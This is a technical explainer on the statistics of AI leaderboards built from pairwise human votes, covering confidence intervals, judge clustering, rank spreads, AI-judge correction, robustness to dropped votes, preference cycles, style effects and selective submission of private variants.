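The bootstrap imitates collecting the votes again. From 10,000 recorded votes, it draws 10,000 at random with replacement, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. It fits Bradley–Terry ratings to the draw, repeats this about 1,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of each model's ratings as its confidence interval. The votes don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry curve, but the method assumes that they are independent draws from one fixed population. It also works badly for models with few votes. If a model has lost only one vote, about 37% of the draws leave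 that loss out, and in those draws the model has no finite rating.

"Sandwich" standard errors come from a formula. Ordinary standard errors depend only on how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, and are right only if the model describes the votes correctly. The sandwich also measures how much the votes really vary:

V = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

The sandwich estimate V contains the variances and covariances of the ratings. H is the curvature, and G is the sum of each vote's slope multiplied by itself. If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, G is about equal to H, and V reduces to the ordinary H⁻¹. Like RDs, ordinary standard errors are too large when ties are common, and the sandwich estimate corrects them. For two equally strong models that tie 35% of the time and have 1,000 votes between them, the correction lowers the standard error of the rating gap from 11 points to 8.9.

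LMSYS compared sandwich and bootstrap confidence intervals on 213,576 Arena votes and found them nearly identical. It chose the sandwich intervals because they were wider in small samples and narrower in large ones. They remain valid if votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry curve, but then they cover the ratings that would best fit an unlimited number of similar votes.

A full Bayesian analysis combines the votes with a joint prior on the ratings, then draws perhaps 10,000 complete lists of ratings from the posterior. The share of lists in which A is above B estimates the probability that A is stronger, and the same lists give each model's probability of holding each rank. This works even for an unbeaten model. The results depend on the prior and the assumed win-probability curve, and they take longer to compute than the sandwich formula.

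| Method | Assumptions | Records how errors in ratings are related |
|---|---|---|
| RD | win-probability curve, independent votes, unrelated errors, a suitable c | no |
| Bootstrap | independent votes from a fixed population | yes, if the program saves each full list |
| Sandwich | independent votes, and plenty of them | yes |
| Bayesian posterior | prior, win-probability curve, independent votes | yes |

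In their basic forms, all four assume independent votes. Real votes often break that assumption.

### When a few judges cast most of the votes

The RD formula adds up information vote by vote, regardless of who voted or on which prompt. A model that wins about half of 2,000 votes against equally rated opponents of known strength will have an RD of about 8, whoever cast the votes.

Now suppose that judges' tastes differ. One judge picks this model 65% of the time and another 35%, and across all judges these percentages have a standard deviation of 15 points. If each judge casts m votes, the variance of the rating is larger than the RD implies by a factor of

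1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the variance in votes that comes from differences between judges. Here it is 0.15²/0.25, or 0.09.

| Judges | Votes per judge | RD | Actual standard error | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 8 | 13 | 738 |
| 10 | 200 | 8 | 34 | 106 |

With ten judges, the RD is less than a quarter of the real error. More votes from the same ten judges would hardly help, because the standard error would still be about 33 points with unlimited votes.

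To fix this, the bootstrap should draw judges instead of votes. With 100 judges, the program draws 100 names with replacement and includes all of a judge's votes each time that judge's name comes up. The spread of the results then includes the differences between judges. The equivalent fix for the sandwich formula is to add up each judge's slopes before multiplying them in G. Neither method works well with only ten judges, because ten are too few to estimate how much judges differ.

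Prompts cause the same problem. UI-Bench's 4,075 votes all concern 30 briefs, so one brief that happens to suit a tool can affect more than a hundred votes. The operator should resample briefs if the ranking is meant to apply to websites in general, but doesn't need to if it is meant only for those 30 briefs.

When both judges and prompts matter, an operator can calculate the standard error three times and combine the results:

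SE² = SE²(judges) + SE²(prompts) − SE²(votes)

Suppose the standard error is 12.8 points when resampling judges, 10 when resampling prompts and 7.8 when resampling single votes. The combined standard error is then √(12.8² + 10² − 7.8²), or about 14.2 points. The last term is subtracted because the first two both include the random variation in votes, so adding them counts it twice.

Large open leaderboards reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. By January 2024, LMSYS had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each, but a few users could have voted hundreds of times.

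Judges can also differ in how sharply they distinguish good outputs from bad ones. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, simulated such judges and fitted ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings. The 95% intervals covered the true scores less than 95% of the time, and coverage fell as votes accumulated because the intervals shrank around biased estimates. Fitting a reliability parameter for each judge kept coverage near 95%. In this simulation every judge was equally likely to see every pair, so with enough votes the bias would distort the gaps between the models' scores but not the models' order.

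### Comparing two models

Suppose A is rated 1500 ± 10 and B 1485 ± 10. The intervals overlap between 1490 and 1495, and many readers would conclude that the votes can't separate the two models. But overlap is the wrong test, because both ratings would have to be wrong in opposite directions at once. The uncertainty of the gap is

SE²(gap) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Each ± 10 corresponds to a standard error of 10/1.96, or 5.1 points. If the errors are independent, the covariance is zero and the standard error of the gap is 7.2 points. A's lead of 15 points is then 2.1 standard errors, and its 95% interval, from 1 to 29 points, only just excludes zero.

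The errors are often not independent, and the correlation between them changes the answer:

| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the gap | A's lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

The correlation depends partly on how the operator fixes the scale. If the models are nearly equal in strength, every pair has the same number of votes, and the average rating is held constant, the correlation is −1/(k − 1) for k models. That is −0.5 for three models but only −0.05 for twenty, so independence is a fair assumption on a large, balanced leaderboard. If the operator instead fixes one model's rating as an anchor, the correlation between the others is 0.5, because any error in the anchor's measured strength shifts all their ratings together. With twenty models, switching from a fixed average to an anchor widens the other models'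 intervals by about 45% but doesn't change the uncertainty in the gaps between models.

Glicko doesn't store covariances, so anyone comparing two Glicko ratings has to assume their covariance is zero. With the other methods, it is better to calculate the uncertainty in the gap directly, either from the covariance matrix or by subtracting one rating from the other in every bootstrap or posterior draw.

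### How many votes a small gap needs

If two models each have n votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, the standard error of the gap between their ratings is 491/√n points. A 20-point gap therefore equals two standard errors when each model has about 2,400 votes, or about 2,500 if the opponents are typically 60 points stronger or weaker.

If the true gap between two models is exactly two standard errors, then about half the time the measured gap will, by chance, be too small to be convincing. An operator who wants an 80% chance of separating the models needs almost twice as many votes.

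| True gap | Votes per model, gap equal to 2 standard errors | Votes per model, 80% chance of separating them | Direct votes between the two, gap equal to 2 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,700 | 19,000 | 4,800 |
| 20 | 2,400 | 4,700 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 390 | 760 | 200 |

Direct votes are four times as efficient here, so 1,200 of them measure the 20-point gap as precisely as 4,800 votes against other opponents. All these figures are for independent votes. If each judge casts 20 votes and tastes differ as in the earlier example, the 2,400 votes needed rise to about 6,500.

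### From ratings to ranks

On November 14, 2025, LMArena published a new way of showing uncertainty in its ranks. Each model has a raw rank, which is its position when the models are sorted by rating, and a rank spread, which runs from the best rank it could have to the worst. Arena calculates the spread from the models' intervals:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

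worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

LMArena's *Search Arena* (2025), a leaderboard for models that search the web, had 13 models on December 3. These are the first eleven:

| Raw rank | Developer | Rating | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1210 ± 11 | 1199–1221 | 1–2 |
| 2 | OpenAI | 1201 ± 12 | 1189–1213 | 1–2 |
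| 3 | xAI | 1164 ± 6 | 1158–1170 | 3–3 |
| 4 | Google | 1142 ± 5 | 1137–1147 | 4–7 |
| 5 | OpenAI | 1139 ± 5 | 1134–1144 | 4–8 |
| 6 | xAI | 1138 ± 5 | 1133–1143 | 4–10 |
| 7 | Perplexity | 1138 ± 5 | 1133–1143 | 4–10 |
| 8 | Anthropic | 1130 ± 5 | 1125–1135 | 5–11 |
| 9 | OpenAI | 1130 ± 4 | 1126–1134 | 6–11 |
| 10 | Anthropic | 1129 ± 5 | 1124–1134 | 6–11 |
| 11 | Perplexity | 1125 ± 5 | 1120–1130 | 8–11 |

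OpenAI's model in fifth place has an interval from 1134 to 1144. Three models have lower ends above 1144, so its best rank is 4. Seven other models (the first four, the sixth, the seventh and the eighth) have upper ends above 1134, so its worst rank is 8. For the ninth and tenth models, these rounded numbers give a best rank of 5 instead of the published 6, presumably because Arena uses unrounded ratings.

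Rank spreads widen quickly when there are fewer votes. In one of Arena's smaller categories, the model in eighth place had 2,371 votes, an interval of ±13 and a rank spread of 3 to 30.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A 95% interval misses the true rating 5% of the time. Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard on November 22, so about 21 of their intervals should miss. A model's rank depends on many ratings, and any of their intervals could be among those 21.

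The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that this number depends on the claim. On the search leaderboard, a claim about the rank of one model chosen in advance involves only that model's 12 comparisons with the others, while a claim about all the ranks involves all 78 pairs.

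Arena's overlap rule already has some correction built in. Two intervals of ±5 stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 10 points, or 2.8 standard errors of the gap. Two equal models would differ by that much about 0.6% of the time, which makes the rule strict enough for about nine comparisons. Here is what each standard gives for OpenAI's fifth-placed model, assuming independent errors:

| Standard | Standard errors required | Gap required between two models at ±5 | Ranks for the fifth-placed model |
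|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair on its own | 1.96 | 7.1 points | 4–7 |
| Arena's overlap rule | 2.77 | 10 points | 4–8 |
| Correction for 12 comparisons | 2.87 | 10.3 points | 4–10 |
| Correction for 78 comparisons | 3.41 | 12.3 points | 4–10 |

On this small leaderboard, the overlap rule comes close to correcting for multiple comparisons. With 427 models there are 90,951 pairs, and correcting for all of them requires a gap of 5 standard errors, or about 18 points between two models rated at ±5. LMSYS acknowledged in its 2024 paper that its ranks technically needed a correction, but the correction widened the intervals, so it showed both the corrected and uncorrected versions.

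Many readers only want to know whether a model is among the best few. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) sorts models into three groups: certainly in the top K, certainly outside it, and unresolved. The fifth-placed search model has corrected ranks of 4 to 10, so it is certainly in the top ten, certainly outside the top three, and unresolved for the top five.

### Sorting by the lower end

Sorting models by the lower end of the interval, as TTS Arena does, can change which model comes first. On the recent Arena text leaderboard, two Google models led with 1526 ± 10 and 1522 ± 5. Their lower ends are 1516 and 1517, so this sorting would put the second model first. Its interval is narrower because it had almost five times as many votes.

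That is a cautious rule for someone choosing a model to use, but it mixes quality with the number of votes, so a model can rise in the ranking because the operator shows it more often. TTS Arena lists a model only after 100 votes and labels it "Preliminary" until it has 300. Even under ideal conditions, the interval is ±68 rating points at 100 votes and ±39 at 300.

### Adding verdicts from an AI judge

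Human votes are expensive. An AI model can judge thousands of pairs cheaply, but its judgements are biased. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) uses a small set of human votes to correct this bias.

Suppose an AI judge picks model X in 62% of 5,000 comparisons. In another 500 comparisons, which people also judged, the AI judge picks X in 60% and people pick it in 55%. The AI judge overrates X by 5 percentage points, so the corrected win rate is 57%.

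The corrected estimate is more precise than the 500 human votes alone only if the AI judge agrees with people often enough. The human votes alone have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If the AI judge disagrees with people in 15% of comparisons, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.8 points, the same as about 720 human votes would give. If it disagrees in 25%, the standard error is 2.3 points, which is worse than using the human votes alone. In LMSYS's sample, GPT-4 and the crowd disagreed in about 24% of comparisons.

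Chatzi and colleagues therefore give the AI judge's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, which their program calculates from the data. With 25% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.45. That lowers the standard error to 2.0, the same as with about 640 human votes.

The program uses the corrected win rates and their covariances to calculate a set of possible ranks for each model. When there are many votes, the sets are designed to include every model's true rank at the same time at least 95% of the time. The program therefore applies a strict standard for separating two models. With 12 models, the gap between their win rates must exceed 4.6 standard errors, whereas a Bonferroni correction for all 66 pairs would require 3.4.

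Chatzi and colleagues tested this on 12 models and Arena votes, repeating each experiment 1,000 times with 6,336 comparisons. They used human votes on all the comparisons as the reference. With GPT-4 as the only judge, the most likely rank differed from the reference for seven models, including the top two. Adding 990 human votes reduced the number to three. The rank sets from GPT-4 alone were narrower, which made them look more certain, but they were wrong more often.

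The method doesn't need the Bradley–Terry curve, but it assumes independent votes from a fixed population. The original dataset's 33,481 votes came from only 13,383 people, so they may not be independent. The method also gives neither model any credit for a tie, so models that tie often get low win rates. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to leaderboards that choose each pair based on earlier votes. Its simulations suggest this can save many human votes.

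### A first place that two votes can change

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing as few as two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes (0.003%) can change which model ranks first.

Trying every possible subset of votes would take too long, so the study estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the votes that supported the leader most, and refitted the ratings to confirm that the ranking changed. The reported changes are therefore real, but this method may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the ranking.

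The two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to Vicuna-13b, ranked 43rd, and Stripedhyena-nous-7b, ranked 45th. Without them, GPT-4-1106-preview overtook GPT-4-0125-preview. Upsets have a large effect because the result is far from the expected score. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its rating nine times as much as a win raises it.

They also repeated the test on ranks that take the intervals into account, where several models can share first place. In that version, any model joining or leaving the group in first place counts as a change.

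| Human votes from | Total votes | Removed to change the top model | Removed to change the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is more robust because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, since even with an AI model as the judge, they had to remove 40 of 2,400 verdicts to change the top place. MT-bench also has only six models, so its top two may be further apart.

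The two-vote result is less alarming than it sounds, because the top two models were nearly level. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, the leader changed in 23 of 100 runs, so it is fair to call such a pair tied.

Even a statistically clear lead can depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose A beats B in 5,150 of 10,000 direct votes. That is a lead of 10 rating points, or three standard errors, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 17. Removing 300 of A's wins, 3% of all the votes, would leave the two models level. With a million votes, a lead of three standard errors is 501,500 wins to 498,500, and removing 0.3% of the votes would be enough. As the number of votes grows, smaller leads count as statistically clear, and removing a smaller share of the votes can erase them.

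The interval doesn't show this because it describes random variation. A random 300 of the 10,000 votes would include about 155 wins for A and 145 for B, so removing them would hardly change the gap. The test by Huang and colleagues removes only votes that favour one side. A random removal would almost never be so one-sided, but a group of unusual voters or a faulty filter could skew the votes in this way. An operator should inspect the votes that the test identifies, but shouldn't delete them merely because they are upsets, since weak models do sometimes give the better answer.

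### What to publish with a ranking

Readers need a dated record of changes to the method, such as Arena's public changelog. In May 2026, for instance, Arena began counting votes from its converted one-model chats. This narrowed the intervals but shifted the mix of prompts towards longer and harder ones, so the ratings became more precise estimates of something slightly different. Readers also need definitions of labels, because leaderboards can use the same label differently. Arena marks a model "preliminary" if it was tested anonymously before its release and doesn't yet have enough votes from afterwards, while TTS Arena uses the word for any model with fewer than 300 votes.

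Besides such a record, a published ranking should state:

- the date, the number of votes for each model, the number of different judges, and the largest number of votes from one judge
- how the program treats ties, what fixes the scale, and how strong any penalty or prior is
- how the operator calculated the intervals, and whether the resampling drew votes, judges or prompts
- the interval for the gap between neighbouring models, or the covariances that readers need to calculate it
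- the possible ranks of each model, and how many comparisons the correction covers
- which votes the operator removed, and whether the rule for removing them existed before the results
- how few votes it would take to change first place

The central claim about A and B is then "A leads B by 15 points, with a 95% interval of 1 to 29 from resampling judges, before any correction for comparisons with other models."

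## What the ratings do not show

Confidence intervals account only for chance variation in the votes. With a million votes they become very narrow, but the ranking can still mislead because people's preferences may not fit on a single scale.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats model C in 60 of 100, and C beats A in 60 of 100. Each model has won 100 of its 200 votes, so a Bradley–Terry fit rates all three at 1000.

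| Pair | Direct result | Result the ratings predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 50% |
| B over C | 60% | 50% |
| C over A | 60% | 50% |

Models can have equal ratings even when voters have a clear preference in every pair, for example when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by the same margin. Ten times as many votes in the same proportions would give the same ratings with narrower uncertainty intervals.

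Even this three-way tie depends on comparing each pair equally often. If A and B meet 300 times and A wins 180, the fit puts A at 1020, C at 1000 and B at 980. Tripling the votes between B and C instead would put B first. When preferences form a cycle, the person who schedules the comparisons can therefore determine which of the three ranks first, unless the program gives every pair the same total weight.

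Even with equal weights, adding a copy of a model can change the other models' ratings. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* warns that this can change a Bradley–Terry ranking. Suppose B's developer enters an identical second version of B, and every pair again gets 100 votes. A then rises to 1017, both versions of B stay at 1000, and C falls to 983. A gains 17 points only because it now faces two copies of a model it beats. If the votes followed the Bradley–Terry curve exactly, the copy would make no difference.

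*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) points out that pooling the preferences of voters who are each consistent can produce a cycle. For example, suppose a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

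There is little evidence that cycles are a serious problem in human votes on AI models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) gives one example from early Chatbot Arena votes. RWKV-4-Raven-14B won at least half its votes against ChatGLM-6B, which won at least half against GPT4All-13B-Snoozy, which beat RWKV. But the public dataset from that period has about 33,000 votes for 190 pairs, an average of about 174 per pair. A win rate based on 174 votes has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, so a small majority could easily be due to chance.

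Another analysis of early Arena votes suggests that the top of the ranking had no cycles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports Copeland scores for 20 models. A model gets one point for each opponent it beats by majority and half a point for each tie. GPT-4 scored 19, so it beat every other model. The next four scored 18, 17, 16 and 15, so each lost only to the models above it. The last three scored 2, 1 and 0, so each lost to every model above it. Any cycles were therefore among the models in sixth to seventeenth place.

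Chance alone produces many apparent cycles. If three models are equally good, each pair's majority can go either way, and two of the eight possible combinations are circular, so a quarter of such trios will show a cycle. *Game Arena* (2026) shows these cycles disappearing as results accumulate, though its data come from AI agents playing the party game Werewolf, not from human votes. Random samples of 1,000 games contained two cycles on average. Samples as large as the full dataset averaged 0.05, and the full dataset had none.

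An operator can look for real cycles by comparing every pair's direct result with the result the ratings predict. In the example with 100 votes per pair, each result is two standard errors from its prediction. If the three models were equal, chance would produce a total discrepancy this large only about once in 2,000 tries. Readers can run this test themselves if the operator publishes the wins and losses for every pair.

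If a cycle is real, a maximal lottery describes it better than a ranking. The lottery gives each model a probability of being chosen, set so that no rival would win more than half its votes on average against a model drawn with those probabilities. In the example, each model gets a probability of one third. If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of one.

### A wrong order without a cycle

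Elo can also rank two models in the wrong order when preferences contain no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows this with a family of three-player games. The error arises because Elo assumes that rating gaps add up, as well as that preferences follow a consistent order.

Suppose A beats both B and C in 55% of votes, while B beats C in 90%, with 1,000 votes for each pair. The order by head-to-head results is A, B, C, but the fitted ratings are 1088 for B, 1025 for A and 887 for C.

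| Pair | Direct result | Result the ratings predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 41% |
| A over C | 55% | 69% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

B comes first because it has 1,350 wins to A's 1,100. When all pairs have the same number of votes, a Bradley–Terry fit always ranks models by total wins. If A beats each of the others with probability γ and B beats C with probability δ, B will wrongly come first whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. At γ = 0.55, a δ above 0.65 is enough. Once γ reaches two thirds, the mistake can't happen in this design.

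Votes on AI outputs could follow this pattern if A has an unusual style and B and C both write ordinary answers, with B's plainly better than C's. About 55% of voters might prefer A's style to an ordinary answer, whether B or C wrote it.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each competitor two numbers, u and v, instead of one:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_i v_j − v_i u_j)))

If every v is 1, this is the usual formula with u as the rating. Otherwise, the same difference can count for more in some pairs than in others. The formula can reproduce any set of win rates among three competitors, including a cycle, as long as no win rate is 0% or 100%. With more competitors, the program can add more pairs of numbers. The method predicted results better than Elo in real games, including chess and StarCraft II, but Bertrand and colleagues didn't test it on votes about AI outputs.

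The pairwise comparison that detects cycles also detects this failure. An operator who announces that B leads A should therefore also report the result of direct votes between the two. In this example, A won 550 of 1,000 direct votes, more than three standard errors above half, so the votes contradict the announcement.

### How the mix of voters decides the order

Suppose programmers prefer A to B 70% of the time, and everyone else prefers B to A 65% of the time. The result depends on how many of the votes come from programmers:

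| Programmers' share of votes | A's win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | −56 |
| 43% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 56% | +42 |
| 80% | 63% | +92 |

None of these leads matches either group's preferences. Programmers put A 147 points ahead, while everyone else puts it 108 points behind. Collecting more votes from the same mix of voters would only make the average more precise.

The mix of prompts affects ratings in the same way. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the share of Chatbot Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If A won 70% of votes on English prompts and 35% on the others, this shift would cut its lead from 82 points to 33, even if neither the models nor voters' preferences changed.

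Preferences on Arena differ by language. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* divided Arena votes by the language of the prompt and measured how often two different language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, disagreed about which of two models was better. For the five most disputed pairs, they disagreed 42% to 47% of the time, usually because voters preferred one model on English prompts and the other on prompts in languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian. Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better against Claude Opus 4 Thinking, the stronger model overall, on non-English prompts than on English ones.

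A maximal lottery based on the pooled votes would always choose Gemini 2.5 Pro. A "robust" lottery, which makes the result for the worst-served language group as good as possible, divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, the robust lotteries did better for the worst-served groups and slightly worse for the best-served ones.

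### What HUMAINE found

HUMAINE, the ranking of 28 chatbots by paid participants in the US and the UK, was designed to measure such differences. For each model, Petrova and colleagues estimated an overall strength and an adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. For each comparison, they added the adjustments for the judge's three groups to each model's overall strength. They estimated all the strengths and adjustments together, shrinking adjustments towards zero when a characteristic seemed to make little difference.

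Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the older groups in both countries.

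These shifts in rank partly reflect how close the models were. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny difference in strength could move one several places. Each group's tournament had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 votes per model. Ratings based on those votes alone would have intervals of about ±50 to ±60 points. Fitting all the groups together reduces this noise, but rating differences reported with intervals would be easier to interpret than changes in rank.

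The differences also cast little doubt on the overall winner. With results weighted to match the two countries' populations, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model. Prolific, describing an earlier version with 27 models, wrote that the group differences were too small to change the top of the ranking fundamentally. Someone choosing a chatbot for young Americans would still want to know that this group ranked another model first.

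Older participants also declared ties more often than the youngest group. Ties made up 12.5% of their overall verdicts, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group, and 39% of their judgements of how well the models did the task, compared with 32%. If a program counts ties as half wins, the extra ties alone make rating gaps slightly smaller among older people.

A model's rank can depend as much on what judges are asked as on who they are. Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. Magistral Medium ranked second for smooth interaction and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. Ranks in that last category are less certain because it had many ties.

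An operator can detect group differences by fitting ratings separately for each group of voters or type of prompt and checking whether the rating gaps between models differ by more than their uncertainty intervals allow. The operator should choose the groups before seeing the results. The published ranking should include each group's share of the votes and any weights applied. Arena publishes separate rankings for eight occupational fields and for expert-level prompts. Expert-level prompts made up only 5.5% of its prompts when the expert ranking started in November 2025, so a model could be much better at expert work without gaining much in the overall ranking.

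### Length and formatting

People often prefer longer, more polished answers. A Bradley–Terry fit can estimate this effect by including the difference in style between the two answers, just as it can include an advantage for the left-hand response:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D + βx)/400))

D is the rating gap. For length, x could be the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' lengths, which is zero when they are equally long. The program estimates β, the number of rating points one unit of x is worth, along with the ratings. Headings, lists and bold text can each have their own x and β.

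Suppose X beats Y in 604 of 1,000 votes, a lead of 73 points. In 700 of the comparisons, X's answer was twice as long as Y's, and X won 64% of them. In the other 300, the answers were equally long, and X won 52%. Fitting the ratings with a term for length gives an effect of 86 points for doubling the length and an adjusted lead of 14 points for X.

Dekoninck and colleagues measured several such effects in Chatbot Arena votes and in an AI model's judgements on a different set of prompts. The table shows how many points each effect was worth in an average comparison. A minus sign means judges tended to choose the answer with less of that quality.

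| Property | Human voters | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 41 | 48 |
| More formal | −15 | −4 |
| Easier to read | 11 | −4 |
| More positive in tone | 8 | 0 |
| More repetitive | −5 | 9 |
| Shown in the favoured position | 3 | 38 |

The 41 points for length would shift an even contest to 56 to 44. Dekoninck and colleagues note that only 50 points separated the first and tenth models on Arena. The 41-point figure is an average over pairs of answers, and a model's rating benefits only to the extent that its answers are longer than its opponents', so writing long answers does not by itself gain a model 41 points.

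These estimates are correlations. A longer answer may win because it covers a point the shorter one leaves out, in which case subtracting the effect of length also subtracts some of the answer's merit. It may also win because padding looks thorough, in which case leaving the effect in rewards padding. The votes alone can't separate the two explanations, but an experiment could if judges compared an answer with a longer version that added no information.

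If model X's answers were always twice as long as other models' answers, the votes on them couldn't show how well X would do at equal length. The adjustment for length would then depend on how much length affected votes between other models, and that effect may not be the same for X.

Arena found that style affected votes on models that search the web differently than in ordinary chat, so in August 2025 it made the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit the default for its search leaderboard. A rating with style terms estimates which model people would prefer if the measured features were equal. An ordinary fit leaves any benefit from those features in the ratings, so the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable.

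Choosing which features to adjust ratings for is a judgement about what counts as quality. Few people would object to removing the advantage an answer gets from its position on the screen. Adjusting for readability is harder to justify, because someone who asks for an explanation wants one that is easy to follow. Formatting might be decoration in a joke but essential in a set of instructions. An operator who adjusts for all three has decided to give answers no credit for being clear and well organised.

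An operator can show the effect of the adjustment most simply by publishing the ratings from before and after it, the list of features and the estimated value of each. If X leads by 73 points before adjustment and 14 after, readers can decide which lead matters for their purpose. They should also know whether the operator chose the features before seeing how each would change the ranking.

### Picking the best of several variants

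A company can improve its rating by testing several versions of a model privately and releasing the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* brought this practice to wide attention in 2025. Its research team came largely from Cohere, an AI company with models on Chatbot Arena. The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March of that year. Meta's total was 43 when they included the leaderboard for models that interpret images.

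Picking the highest score inflates a rating even when all the variants are equally good, because one of them will have been lucky. The expected inflation is

m × standard error of one variant's rating

where m is the average highest value among that many random draws from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. For two draws m is 0.56, for ten it is 1.54, for 27 about 2.0 and for 50 about 2.25. With the usual standard error of 347/√n points for n evenly matched votes without ties, this gives:

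| Equal variants tested | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

In its reply to the paper, Arena said the gain was around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives almost the same figure if a third of the votes are ties, which make ratings more precise.

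The inflation shrinks as the released model receives new votes. A model chosen from 27 equal variants with 1,000 votes each starts about 22 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, the old ones make up a third of the total, and the inflation falls to about 7 points. If the operator discards the votes cast before the choice, the inflation disappears.

Real variants usually differ in strength, so part of the gain from choosing the top scorer lasts. Suppose ten variants have true strengths with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 1,000 votes. The top scorer will score about 35 points above the variants' average. About 27 of those points reflect a real difference in what Arena's voters prefer, and the other 8 are luck. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. But a rival that submits just one version doesn't get this benefit, and the selected variant may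 suit Arena's voters better than its eventual users.

The researchers' simulation produced larger gains, which the paper gives both as about 100 points from ten variants and as about 50 from twenty. By the formula above, the scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first figure and 27 to produce the second. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. The objection is fair, so the simulation is poor evidence for any particular gain.

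The researchers also tested this on the real leaderboard by entering the same version of Aya Vision 8B twice under different names. The two entries scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, since the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But a company that could keep only one of the scores would choose 1069. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects more than luck.

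Arena said its policy prevented companies from reporting only their highest test score, because Arena published a score only for the released model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found this reply disappointing. A company that sees the private scores can still choose which model to release, while the other models' scores stay hidden.

Selection among privately tested variants is visible in the data if the released models tend to lose points as new votes arrive. An operator can reveal it by reporting the number of variants tested and separate ratings for votes cast before and after release. Publishing every variant's score would give readers the complete results.

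### Unequal sampling and retired models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found large differences in how often models appeared. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. On its busiest day, a model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a smaller company.

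Arena disputed an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models, saying the true share was 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the 8.8% counted only fully open-source models, not those that only have downloadable weights. The paper's current estimates are 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for those with only downloadable weights, or 38.6% together. Arena also said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

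Extra votes don't raise a model's rating by themselves, but its developer can learn from them what Arena's visitors ask. A company that serves its model through its own interface can collect every prompt sent to the model, while a developer whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of its conversations. Old prompts help developers prepare for new ones because some recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

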